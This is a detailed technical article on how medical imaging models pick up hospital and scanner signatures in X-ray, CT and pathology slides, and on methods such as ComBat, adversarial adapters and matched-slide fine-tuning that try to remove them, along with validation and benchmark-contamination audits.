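Random guessing would score about 0.25. Shuffling the pixels destroys every shape and texture and leaves only the mix of brightness values. Dack and Dai had already given each image the same average and spread of brightness, but the mix still helped identify its source. The outlines may reflect differences in patients or their posture. The lungs filled about 33% of a typical PadChest image and 26% of a typical CheXpert image.

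Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, could also tell the four collections apart almost perfectly using only X-rays taken from back to front, so the direction of the beam can't explain the result. When it varies, beam direction is a useful clue to which collection an image came from, because portable machines usually take the image from the front, which makes the heart look larger.

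They also trained seven kinds of network to detect disease on one collection and tested them on the others. For DenseNet161, the AUROC fell from 0.944 on PadChest to 0.814 on the NIH collection and 0.646 on CheXpert. These losses don't show that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, since each network trained on images from only one hospital and had no others to compare them with. The results also varied widely with the network's design, and those trained on MIMIC scored from 0.49 to 0.86 on PadChest.

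Some radiological cues are much easier to remove than a stain:

| Cue | Scan | Can cropping or masking remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Side markers, text and arrows | X-ray | Usually, if they lie outside the body |
| Patient's position | X-ray | Partly, as the angle still affects the organs' shapes |
| Portable machine | X-ray | Its text label, but not its effect on the image |
| Tubes, drains and pacemakers | X-ray | Not without hiding tissue too |
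| Field strength and pulse timing | MRI | No, they affect the whole image |
| Reconstruction software | CT and MRI | No, it affects the whole image |

Tubes and pacemakers differ from the other cues because they accompany illness at almost every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung. A network that detects the drain could do well at new hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

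### CT

Less of the CT evidence is about site prediction. CT software builds each image from many X-ray measurements, and a setting called the reconstruction kernel makes the image either sharper and noisier or smoother and more blurred. Hospitals choose different kernels, so the kernel's effect on an image could reveal which hospital it came from, even though CT has a standard brightness scale.

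*Multivariate testing and effect size measures for batch effect evaluation* cites many studies in which the site, scanner or settings changed measurements from CT, PET and MRI images. *Development of a robust radiomic biomarker of progression-free survival* treated the kernel and the use of contrast dye as sources of unwanted variation in lung cancer scans. Dack and Dai also mention an earlier study that predicted the scanner's manufacturer from head CT scans.

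*Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) found that every foundation model it tested performed close to chance on a benchmark for retrieving scans by their embeddings. The paper suggests that the closest matches may share a scanner, protocol or reconstruction kernel rather than a medical finding. That would resemble the Pittsburgh slides, which mostly matched other Pittsburgh slides, but the study didn't check where the matches came from.

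### How does the evidence compare with that from slides?

Near-perfect source prediction is arguably less surprising for X-rays than for TCGA slides. Most of the X-ray tests compared whole collections that separate teams had gathered, labelled and converted to image files. TCGA's sites contributed to a single programme with common requirements, yet networks could still tell the sites apart when all the slides showed the same type of cancer.

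The evidence that disease predictions can use the source of an image is more direct in radiology. Zech and colleagues changed the link between hospital and disease while training whole networks on real X-rays, and DeGrave and colleagues changed the cue itself. The comparable experiments on slides came in 2026, when Carretero's and Grisi's groups trained only small classifiers on top of frozen models. Howard and colleagues' test of the Chicago slides depended on three patients.

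The slide research gives a better measure of how much site affects accuracy across many prediction tasks. Howard and colleagues tested 58 tasks in the same archive, with and without separating the training and test sites. When radiologists test a network on another collection, the patients, labels and machines usually change at once, so it is harder to tell how much of any change in accuracy is due to site.

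The size of the effect in one field is a poor guide to its size in the other. Pneumonia was 28 times as common in Mount Sinai's images as in NIH's, and the AUROC of the network trained on both hospitals' images fell from 0.931 across both to 0.805 or less within either one. Steiner and colleagues found a far smaller drop for TP53 mutations within TCGA's source codes.

Slide researchers also depend more on one archive than X-ray researchers do. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (2022) notes that the vast majority of the studies it reviews used TCGA, so the same uneven mix of sites could have affected many of their results. X-ray researchers have at least four large public collections from different hospitals, and can train on one and test on the others.

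## Can the site signature be removed?

Researchers can weaken the site signature, but nobody has shown that any method removes it completely while preserving all the signs of disease. Adjusting the colours of the slides barely reduces a model's ability to identify the site. Corrections to the embeddings can bring site prediction close to chance, but they can also erase real differences between patients if site and disease are correlated. The most promising methods train networks on the same tissue stained and scanned in several ways, so that the images differ only in laboratory technique.

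### Changing the colours

Stain normalisation adjusts an image's colours to match a reference image. The Reinhard method adjusts each colour channel as a whole. The Macenko method estimates the colours of the two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and how much of each dye every pixel contains, then redraws the image using the reference's dye colours and strengths. Greyscale conversion discards hue.

Colour augmentation randomly alters the hue, saturation and brightness of the training tiles instead of standardising them. A hospital's slides then no longer have a consistent tint, so tint becomes a less useful cue.

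The average AUROC for predicting the site stayed above 0.85 with every normalisation method Howard and colleagues used. Greyscale conversion lowered it most. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, found even less benefit from the Macenko method, which never lowered the AUROC for site by more than 0.024 in their tests on colon and stomach cancer.

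Recolouring does not remove differences in texture, and when Howard and colleagues tested it, even the average red, green and blue values still varied between sites. Standardising the texture as well might hide the site better, but they warn that texture also reflects the tumour's biology.

Even a colour correction can remove biological information. A tile packed with tumour cells looks mostly blue-purple because it contains many nuclei, while a tile of scar tissue looks mostly pink. If software gives both the same average colour, it makes the first pinker and the second bluer, which shrinks a real difference between them.

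Normalisation may still improve disease predictions. When Howard and colleagues kept training and test sites separate, fewer labels became unpredictable with colour correction than without it, and Macenko normalisation helped most. This comparison is rough because the set of predictable labels differed slightly between methods. The researchers suggest that when the stain is a subtler cue, the network is more likely to learn from the tissue. They therefore recommend colour methods to improve accuracy at new hospitals, but not to hide the site.

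Foundation models limit what colour augmentation can do. Schoenpflug and colleagues point out that most methods for handling stain variation assume that researchers train the image network themselves. A team that uses a frozen model can normalise its slides first, but augmentation will not change how the model turns a tile into an embedding.

### Correcting the embeddings with ComBat

The alternative is to leave the image alone and correct the numbers that the network produces. ComBat, the most common method, comes from genetics, where it adjusts measurements that different laboratories made in separate batches. Murchan and colleagues used each contributing site as a batch. The method describes each number in an embedding as:

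Y = α + γ + δε

Here Y is the value for one tile, α is the average over all sites, γ is the amount by which the tile's site shifts the value, δ is the factor by which the site stretches or shrinks the spread, and ε is the remaining variation between tiles. The corrected value is:

Y* = (Y − α − γ) / δ + α

Suppose a number averages 5 across all sites but 7 at one hospital, where its spread is twice as large as usual. Then γ and δ are both 2, and a tile from that hospital with a value of 9 gets a corrected value of (9 − 5 − 2) / 2 + 5 = 6.

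Estimates of γ and δ would be unreliable for a site with few slides, so ComBat pulls the estimates for each number in the embedding towards that site's typical values across all the numbers.

The AUROCs for predicting the site were:

| Cancer | Network | No correction | Macenko | ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | ResNet50, trained on photographs | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.887 |
| Colon | ResNet50, trained on tissue | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.506 |
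| Colon | CTransPath, trained on tissue | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.580 |
| Stomach | ResNet50, trained on photographs | 0.978 | 0.954 | 0.591 |
| Stomach | ResNet50, trained on tissue | 0.975 | 0.955 | 0.528 |
| Stomach | CTransPath, trained on tissue | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.534 |

Murchan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the result from chance in five of the six cases. Correcting only the shift, γ, worked almost as well as the full method, while correcting only the spread had much less effect, so the site a sample comes from mostly affects the average of these embeddings.

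The researchers also mapped where ComBat changed the embeddings most on a few slides. These areas included pen marks on slides from Asterand, and tissue folds, debris and fat on slides from Barretos Cancer Hospital. Tumour areas changed less. But on slides from the Greater Poland Cancer Center, ComBat mainly altered loose connective tissue, which is normal tissue rather than an artefact.

The effect on other predictions varied. With CTransPath, the AUROCs were:

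| Prediction | Cancer | Differs between sites? | Before ComBat | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded race | Colon | Yes | 0.835 | 0.471 |
| Recorded race | Stomach | Yes | 0.813 | 0.627 |
| Response to first treatment | Stomach | Yes | 0.680 | 0.554 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colon | Yes | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| KRAS mutation | Colon | Yes | 0.598 | 0.521 |
| TP53 mutation | Colon | Yes | 0.686 | 0.680 |
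| BRAF mutation | Colon | No | 0.728 | 0.741 |
| Microsatellite instability | Colon | No | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| Microsatellite instability | Stomach | No | 0.753 | 0.814 |

After correction with ComBat, the models could still predict labels that did not differ between sites, but most of the labels that did differ became harder to predict. Only the two declines for race were statistically significant. Murchan and colleagues conclude that the models had been using the site to predict treatment response, and that ComBat preserves real signs of disease. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if ComBat had removed real signs of disease wherever the disease differed between sites.

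### What if site and disease go together?

ComBat, as Murchan and colleagues describe it, has no term for the disease. If one hospital's tumours differ from another's for biological reasons, the method treats the difference as a site effect and removes it.

Take the two hospitals from the earlier example, where 80 of the 100 slides from A are positive and 20 of the 100 from B. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for every positive tumour and 0 for every negative one, and that staining has no effect on it. It averages 0.8 at A, 0.2 at B and 0.5 overall. ComBat would subtract about 0.3 from every slide from A and add about 0.3 to every slide from B:

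| Tumour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, hospital A | 1 | 0.7 |
| Negative, hospital A | 0 | −0.3 |
| Positive, hospital B | 1 | 1.3 |
| Negative, hospital B | 0 | 0.3 |

The average difference between positive and negative tumours falls from 1 to 0.64. The correction also creates a site effect, because positive tumours from the two hospitals used to have the same value and now differ by 0.6. If all of A's slides were positive and all of B's negative, every slide would end up at 0.5, and the value would no longer distinguish positive tumours from negative ones.

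One solution is to include the disease in the model, so that ComBat estimates the site's effect among patients with the same diagnosis. This works if each hospital has both positive and negative patients. If each diagnosis comes from only one hospital, no calculation can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the site.

Carretero and colleagues tested ComBat in experiments that gradually strengthened the link between site and diagnosis in the training data. With ComBat, their score, which averages accuracy across all strengths of that link, fell in 34 of 48 combinations of foundation model, aggregator and dataset. The average loss was small, at 0.63 percentage points, but the effect varied widely. For lymph nodes, the score rose in 9 of 12 combinations, in one case from 66.2% to 74.0%. For breast cancer in TCGA, it fell in 11 of 12, and KEEP, one of the two most robust models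 on that task, dropped from 85.7% to 77.2% with the simpler aggregator.

Carretero and colleagues suggest that ComBat may remove information that is useful for diagnosis. KEEP probably had more of this information to lose, because its breast cancer predictions had held up well without any correction.

ComBat also has no estimates of γ and δ for a hospital outside the training data, so somebody must first collect a batch of its slides. A patient's result would then depend on who else was in the batch. Suppose the number in the example is already 1 for positive tumours at a new hospital, and the first ten patients all happen to be positive. Shifting the batch to the usual average of 0.5 would make all ten look halfway between positive and negative.

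Murchan and colleagues applied ComBat to slides of 104 colon cancer patients from CPTAC, a separate collection, using the corrected TCGA data as the reference. Compared with uncorrected embeddings, the AUROC rose from 0.622 to 0.691 for BRAF mutations but fell from 0.853 to 0.815 for microsatellite instability and from 0.603 to 0.522 for KRAS mutations. The margins of error were at least 0.11, so these changes may be due to chance. For TP53 mutations, the AUROC after correction was 0.675 within TCGA but 0.500, no better than chance, on the CPTAC patients, so the score within TCGA does not show that the prediction rested on the tissue.

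Similar corrections reduced errors in the PathoROB benchmark. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* that choosing a more robust model and correcting its embeddings considerably lowered the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals, but did not eliminate it. BIFOLD points out that the corrections do not require retraining the foundation model, which would be expensive.

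### Training an adapter to hide the site

Researchers can train a network to make the site hard to identify, rather than estimate each site's effect. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) added a small trainable network, called an adapter, after a frozen foundation model. The adapter transforms each embedding, then one classifier uses the result to predict the disease and another uses it to predict the hospital.

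The hospital classifier learns in the usual way. Normally, training would also adjust the adapter to make the hospital classifier's job easier. A "gradient reversal layer" between them flips the sign of that adjustment, so the adapter changes in the direction that makes the job harder. In effect, the adapter minimises:

L(disease) − λ × L(hospital)

Each L measures the errors of one classifier, and λ sets the weight of hiding the hospital during training. Zhang set it to 0.5. After training, the hospital classifier is no longer needed.

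The test used 80 breast cancer slides, 20 from each of four TCGA hospitals, all from White women aged 60 to 79. The disease task was to distinguish ductal from lobular cancer. Some of the average accuracies were:

| Model | Hospital, before | Hospital, after | Disease, before | Disease, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 92% | 48% | 87% | 86% |
| Phikon | 85% | 45% | 85% | 88% |
| H-optimus-0 | 81% | 34% | 91% | 92% |
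| UNI2-h | 79% | 19% | 92% | 92% |
| UNI | 78% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Virchow | 71% | 18% | 91% | 91% |

Guessing among four equally common hospitals would be right 25% of the time. The adapter apparently hid the hospital's identity in several models with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, though the hospital could still be identified fairly often from Phikon and Phikon-v2.

However, the disease task was unusually easy because Zhang kept only tiles that another foundation model, CONCH, had already assigned to the correct cancer type with high confidence. An adapter could discard many subtle signs of disease and still do well on such tiles. Zhang also balanced the diagnoses and hospitals when choosing slides. If one hospital had supplied most of the lobular cancers, hiding the hospital would have meant hiding some of the evidence for lobular cancer.

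*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), a later version of the work, reports that the method also preserved or improved disease classification on data from several centres, particularly on data unlike the training set.

*fmMAP* (Nguyen and Ho, 2026) focuses on the features worth keeping. It uses supervised UMAP, which rearranges the embeddings so that similar tiles stay close together and tiles with the same label move even closer. Across eight foundation models, this lowered site-prediction accuracy and raised average tissue-type accuracy to more than 96%.

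The robustness index also improved for all eight models, but partly because of how the method works. The index rises when tiles of the same class are close together, and supervised UMAP uses the class labels to bring them together. A map trained to separate tumour from normal tissue may also discard information that would help predict a mutation, because the training doesn't reward keeping it.

Another way to remove information about the stain is to describe the tissue in words. Zhang, Hoadley and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, convert each tile into text and then the text into an embedding. The text can describe crowded, irregular nuclei without mentioning the shade of pink around them. But the embedding would also lose any feature that nobody has a word for.

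### Why a failed probe doesn't prove that the site is gone

Even if one site classifier scores no better than chance, another may still be able to predict the site. Suppose two numbers in an embedding are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. They are always equal at hospital A and always opposite at hospital B. Each number has the same average and spread at both hospitals, so ComBat has nothing to correct. A linear probe, which can only use a weighted sum of the two numbers, has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every slide from A and −1 for every slide from B.

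ComBat corrects each number in an embedding separately, so it cannot remove a site effect that lies in how the numbers vary together. Murchan and colleagues suspect that such an effect explains their one clear failure, the colon cancer embeddings from the network trained on photographs. *DeepComBat*, a neural-network version developed for brain scans, is meant to correct these joint effects too, and its developers report that it removed them better than earlier methods.

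A site classifier can also identify sites fairly well in individual test folds even when its average performance is near chance. For colon cancer with CTransPath, the classifier's average AUROC after ComBat was 0.580, which was not significantly better than chance, but its scores in the five test folds ranged from 0.435 to 0.803. With only 422 patients from 14 sites, a classifier may also fail because it has too few examples to learn from.

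Adversarial training trains the adapter against a single classifier that is itself still learning, so the adapted embeddings may still contain site information in a form that this classifier cannot detect. A fairer test would freeze the adapter and train several new classifiers on its output, including more powerful ones. Zhang trained separate classifiers on the original embeddings, but does not say whether the hospital accuracies after adaptation come from new classifiers or from the one used to train the adapter.

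### Removing the reward for recognising the site

A network trained from the start on disease labels will learn to recognize the site if that helps it predict the labels. In *Ranking Loss and Sequestering Learning for Reducing Image Search Bias in Histopathology*, Mazaheri, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) changed the training so that resemblance between slides from the same hospital no longer counted.

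One method starts with a "ranking loss" designed for image search. The network predicts each tile's diagnosis by a vote among the other tiles in its group, giving more weight to those with more similar embeddings. Training adjusts the network to bring the vote closer to the correct diagnosis. In a second version, called sequestering, the vote excludes tiles from the same hospital as the tile being classified.

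Suppose a positive tile has three neighbours. One is positive, comes from the same hospital and has a weight of 0.5. The other two come from elsewhere, one positive with a weight of 0.2 and one negative with a weight of 0.3. The vote for "positive" is correct at 0.7, but most of it comes from the tile from the same hospital. Removing that tile and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 lowers the vote to 0.4, so the network must learn what the original tile has in common with the positive one from elsewhere.

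The researchers trained EfficientNet to distinguish two types of lung cancer and two types of brain tumour. They then predicted the hospital from its embeddings, and tested the diagnosis on hospitals that they had left out of training:

| Training method | Lung: hospital | Lung: diagnosis | Brain: hospital | Brain: diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 73.2% | 67.9% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
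| Ranking loss | 45.9% | 67.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Ranking loss with sequestering | 41.0% | 72.8% | 43.8% | 79.7% |

The ranking loss alone caused most of the drop in the probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital, but it did not improve diagnosis at new hospitals. Sequestering accounted for all of the improvement in diagnosis, though it lowered the probe's accuracy only slightly further. The probe's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how much a correction will improve diagnosis at new hospitals.

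The improvements are also small in absolute terms. There were only 81 lung slides and 74 brain slides, so sequestering led to four more correct diagnoses in one group and six more in the other.

Sequestering works only if each diagnosis comes from several hospitals. If all the positive slides came from hospital A and all the negative ones from hospital B, only negative tiles would be left to vote on a positive tile. If two hospitals use similar stains, the stain can still influence votes between their slides.

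### Using the same tissue more than once

The link between site and disease is not a problem when comparing images of the same tissue. If a laboratory scans one slide on two machines, any difference between the images must come from the machines, because the disease is the same in both.

*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* used this principle to train models for two tasks in colorectal cancer. One was to predict survival and the other was to predict whether an early tumour had spread to the lymph nodes. The study covered 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients and eight foundation models, which the researchers left unchanged. They added two penalties when training the small task model on top:

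- The first penalty falls when the task model gives similar embeddings to the same spot on different scanners, and different embeddings to tissue from different patients.
- The second is the squared difference between the final scores for two scans of the same slide.

The survival test included 2,875 patients with two sections each. A British laboratory had prepared and scanned one section, 4 micrometres thick. A Norwegian laboratory had stained the other, 5 micrometres thick, and scanned it on five machines. With ordinary training, models based on six of the foundation models gave two images of the same patient the same classification 90% to 93% of the time. The figure was about 86% for Phikon-v2 and about 80% for Hibou-L. With the penalties, agreement rose above 95% for all but those two, and survival predictions stayed about as accurate or improved.

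Accuracy improved more clearly on the lymph node task. With Virchow2, the average AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and agreement between images rose from 83% to 97%.

None of this removed scanner information from the foundation models' embeddings. A linear probe trained on one group of patients still identified the scanner correctly for at least 98.6% of images from another group. The task models had learned not to use most of that information, which matters more for a diagnosis than whether a probe can detect it.

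The researchers had to choose the weight of the penalties carefully, because a higher weight always made the predictions more consistent but, beyond a certain point, also made them less accurate. A model that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly consistent but couldn't tell patients apart. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the foundation model and the task, so anyone using the method needs extra data to set it.

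### Fine-tuning the foundation model

The same idea can make the foundation model itself more robust, so users do not have to correct each task model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced SPECTRA and applied it to seven foundation models. The training images came from PLISM, the collection in which neighbouring sections of the same tissue were stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven scanners.

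SPECTRA adds a small set of adjustable weights, less than 5% of the model's size, and leaves the rest frozen. At each step, the model receives a tile with one combination of stain and scanner and must find the matching spot among 900 tiles with another combination. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising either does not help. Leaving aside some extra weighting by tissue type, the penalty for each tile is:

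L = −log [ exp(s₊ / τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ / τ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the tile and its true match, the sum covers all the candidates, and τ is a constant, 0.07. With three candidates, if the true match has a similarity of 0.9 and the others have 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is about 0.2. If the true match has 0.8 instead and a wrong tile has 0.9, the penalty is about 1.6.

Filiot and colleagues had reported similar gains in July 2026 after fine-tuning ten models. They work at Waiv, a company that has released two of the tuned models, and they did not disclose their method. The average scores on PathoROB's robustness index, where 1 means that tissue class completely outweighs the hospital among a tile's neighbours, were:

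| Model | Before | After Waiv's method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA raised the index for all seven of its models, by 0.048 to 0.366, with the weakest models gaining most. Most ended up near 0.9. These scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. They also have an interest in the result, since the paper's contact address is at Sophont, a medical AI company. Unlike Waiv, they published their training code, so others can check the method.

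Disease predictions generally improved too. Filiot and colleagues tested ten models on 63 whole-slide tasks, including predicting mutations and survival. The average score rose for every model, and from 54.9 to 56.6 overall. With SPECTRA, the average AUROC over 38 classification tasks rose for all seven models. But several models became worse calibrated (their scores matched the true probabilities less well), and in the TCGA part of PathoROB, slightly fewer of a tile's neighbours belonged to the right class.

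Some of the site signature remains even at a score of 0.9, where one in ten of the neighbours that the index counts still shares the tile's hospital but not its tissue class. A probe can still identify the hospital when the index is high, as the earlier results for Virchow2 showed. Fine-tuning also helped some models much less than others. On lymph nodes, Waiv's method raised Phikon's index only from 0.01 to 0.24, so most of the counted neighbours still shared the tile's hospital but not its tissue class.

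Teams without matched slides can try to imitate them. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter inside a foundation model using heavily altered copies of ordinary images. Models trained with the adapter showed fewer signs of information about the source dataset, though the researchers say only that its features "may" be more robust.

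Altered copies of slides include only the differences that someone programmed. Matched slides capture real differences in staining and scanning, but PLISM's neighbouring sections come from the same preserved blocks, so training on them cannot make a model ignore differences in how hospitals fix tissue. TCGA's slides also differ in fixation, and its users cannot get another piece of each tumour from the hospitals.

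## What test would show that a disease prediction does not rest on the site?

No single test can show that a disease prediction does not rest on the site. The best evidence is that the model distinguishes patients with the disease from patients without it inside each of several hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Such a model might still use a trait that accompanies the disease everywhere, but it can't be succeeding by telling hospitals apart. Many published models have been tested less strictly. Saldanha, Loeffler and colleagues (2023), in *Self-supervised attention-based deep learning for pan-cancer mutation prediction from histopathology*, point out that most earlier studies of biomarkers across many cancers used only one large cohort.

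### What each test can rule out

The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Prospective use means running the model on new patients as they arrive, instead of on archived slides.

| Test | What a good result rules out | A shortcut that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of tiles or slides | Memorising single images | Recognising a patient from another tile or slide |
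| Patient split | Recognising individual patients | Recognising the site's stain |
| Site split | Recognising a site from the training data | A stain shared by sites in different folds, or a cue common to a whole collection |
| One outside dataset | Cues found only in the first collection | A stain that goes with the disease in both datasets |
| Several new sites, each scored alone | Telling sites apart | A trait that accompanies the disease everywhere, such as a high tumour grade |
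| Prospective use | Quirks in how somebody chose the archived cases | A local routine tied to the diagnosis, such as a separate scanner for suspected cancers |

In the weakest test, tiles from the same patient appear in both the training and test data, which can make the results very misleading. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy was up to 41 percentage points higher with this overlap.

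A patient split fixes that, but it can still miss a model that relies on the site. *Performance comparison between multi-center histopathology datasets of a weakly-supervised deep learning model* (Carrillo-Perez, Ortuno and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to detect pancreatic cancer. TCGA has very few slides of healthy pancreas, so the researchers added slides from GTEx, a public collection of healthy tissue. All 203 tumour samples came from TCGA, and 855 of the 861 healthy ones came from GTEx. The researchers standardised the stains and kept each patient in a single fold, and the network reached an AUROC of 0.997.

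A classifier that recognised only the collection would also score 0.997 on those samples. It would rank every tumour above the 855 GTEx samples and equal to the other six. Counting each tie as half gives (855 + 3) / 861.

The researchers then tested the network on CPTAC, a separate US collection of tumour slides whose tumours and healthy tissue came from the same programme. The AUROC fell to 0.668, and accuracy was 67%, slightly worse than calling every sample a tumour. When they mapped the network's features, the few healthy TCGA samples clustered with the TCGA tumours. A second network, trained on CPTAC, scored 0.872 within CPTAC and 0.839 on the combined TCGA and GTEx samples.

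Training and testing on slides from different TCGA hospitals probably wouldn't have exposed the problem. The network would still have learned to classify TCGA slides as tumours, and that rule would have worked on the test slides.

### How one outside dataset can mislead

An outside dataset tests for a site shortcut only if the link between stain and disease differs from the one in the training data. Suppose a network has learned that bluish slides are usually positive. The outside dataset has 100 patients from a hospital with bluish slides, 70 of them positive, and 100 from a hospital with pinkish slides, 30 of them positive. If the network uses only the stain, its AUROC is 0.70 on the whole dataset but 0.50 within each hospital, even though neither hospital was in the training data.

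This could easily happen. Specialist centres might attract advanced tumours and follow similar laboratory routines, or the same institution might have contributed to both collections. The second possibility is hard to exclude for CPTAC, the usual outside test for TCGA models. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) could not reliably match the site identifiers in the CPTAC collections they used to those in TCGA, so they describe CPTAC as a separate collection without claiming that its institutions differ from TCGA's.

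If the link were reversed, the same network would score 0.30, and a network that used both the stain and a real sign of disease might look useless.

Results can differ greatly between two outside datasets. The pancreatic network that scored 0.668 on CPTAC scored 0.834 on tissue microarrays, which are slides that hold small samples from many patients. Testing only on the microarrays would have made the network look much better.

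Chance can also affect results on small datasets. *Prediction of homologous recombination deficiency from routine histology* tested TCGA-trained models that predict a fault in DNA repair. In pancreatic cancer, the AUROC was 0.58 within TCGA and 0.81 on CPTAC, but the CPTAC result was not statistically significant. These figures therefore do not establish that the model works better outside TCGA.

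Calculating the AUROC within each hospital, as Steiner and colleagues did within TSS codes, avoids being misled by differences between hospitals. If the hospitals are small, researchers can combine the comparisons:

AUROC within sites = Σ Rₛ / Σ (Pₛ × Nₛ)

Pₛ and Nₛ are the numbers of positive and negative patients at site s, and Rₛ is the number of positive-negative pairs at that site that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Suppose one hospital has 10 positive and 5 negative patients, and the model ranks 40 of the 50 pairs correctly. Another hospital has 4 positive and 5 negative patients, and the model ranks 9 of the 20 pairs correctly. The combined figure is (40 + 9)/(50 + 20) = 49/70, or 0.70.

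The separate figures are 0.80 and 0.45, so the combined figure hides a possible failure at the second hospital. But nine patients are too few to distinguish a failure from chance, so a useful test needs sites with a reasonable number of patients of both kinds.

Howard and colleagues warn that a model can pass external validation and still retain biases it learned from the stains in TCGA slides. It might do well at a hospital whose slides resemble none of TCGA's, then make wrong predictions for patients at another whose slides look like those from Christiana, a TCGA site. They suggest that if the outcome varies heavily between the training sites, a model may need prospective testing at each hospital before use.

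### The audit of vision-language benchmarks

Some vision-language models answer written questions about a slide, and developers compare them on fixed sets of these questions, called benchmarks. The training slides and the benchmark slides often both come from TCGA. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues used TCGA barcodes to check eight training collections against four benchmarks for shared patients and sites.

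They calculated two ratios. If C is the set of patients (cases) in a collection and T is the set of TSS codes, then:

Case overlap = |C_test ∩ C_train| / |C_test|

Site overlap = |T_test ∩ T_train| / |T_test|

Case overlap is the share of the benchmark's patients who are also in the training data, and site overlap is the share of its TSS codes that also appear there. Suppose a benchmark has five patients: two with the code BH, two with A7 and one with a third code. The training data include one of these BH patients and other patients from BH and A7, but nobody from the third code. Case overlap is then 1/5, or 20%, and site overlap is 2/3, or 67%.

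Four of the five patients, or 80%, have a code that is in the training data. Site overlap is lower because it counts each code once, regardless of how many patients have it. It can also miss shared institutions, because an institution has a different code for each cancer. In the TCGA slides that Parreño Centeno and colleagues used, 510 codes corresponded to 166 recorded institution names, some of which may be different names for the same institution.

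The WSI-VQA benchmark shows why both ratios matter. Its training and test sets share no patients, but 100% of the TSS codes in the test set also appear in the training set.

Other pairs of training and test sets share patients too. WSI-Bench's training set contains every patient in the WSI-VQA test set and 92.3% of those in SlideBench's TCGA questions. These are among the most contaminated pairs. WSI-Bench's training set also contains 83.1% of the patients in its own test set. One training collection, SlideInstruction+, shares no patients with any of the four benchmarks and contains only 10% to 11% of the TSS codes in three of them.

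These counts are the strongest part of the audit because they come directly from the barcodes. If anything, they are too low, since the check misses slides that have lost their barcodes. Given the overlap, high scores on these benchmarks can't be taken as evidence of performance at new hospitals. There is weaker evidence for how much the overlap raises the scores.

Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the TSS code from two foundation models' embeddings of 6,756 slides. The AUROC was 0.955 for CONCH and 0.980 for TITAN. The team concludes that the site signature has become sharper since Howard and colleagues' tests in 2021. But Howard and colleagues tested each cancer separately, whereas these probes covered many cancers. Because the TSS code depends on the cancer type, recognizing the cancer could help a probe predict the code.

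A probe that recognised only the cancer type could reach similar AUROCs. If a code covers only breast cancer, and 10% of the slides from other codes also show breast cancer, the probe ranks the code's own slides above the other 90% and ties with the 10%, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. For a cancer that makes up 4% of the other slides, the AUROC is 0.98. The results may well reflect information about the institution, but the AUROCs alone don't show it.

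The researchers also ran WSI-LLaVA, a vision-language model trained on WSI-Bench, on SlideBench. They compared its accuracy on patients in its training data with its accuracy on "clean" ones:

| Questions | Patients in training data | Clean patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |
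| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |

The clean groups are very small. The 64.3% in the microscopy row is 9 correct answers out of 14, and one more correct answer would have almost closed the gap. In the largest group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −10 to +17 points.

The third row includes all of the second, so the subsets are not independent, although Zhang and colleagues call them independent and treat the agreement between the four rows as the reliable signal. The 14 microscopy and 44 diagnosis questions also add up to 58, so all four rows may be based on the same 58 clean questions. Zhang and colleagues do acknowledge that the size of the gap is imprecise.

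The comparison also involves patients the model had trained on, so it can't show how much a model gains from sharing only a hospital with the test patients. The published scores don't show this either. The model with the highest SlideBench score, 89.6%, had trained on 92.3% of the patients, but SlideChat scored 81.2% without training on any of them, and PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% despite having trained on 94.3%.

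### How to audit a disease model

A team that has trained a model on TCGA to predict a mutation can check in five steps whether the predictions depend on the site. A sceptical reader with the predictions and barcodes can do most of these steps too.

1. Count the positive and negative patients at each site, after merging the TSS codes that belong to one institution. Howard and colleagues recommend that every study of a multi-site dataset report this.
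2. Score a baseline that knows only the site. Give each test patient the share of positive patients among the training patients from the same site, and calculate the AUROC.
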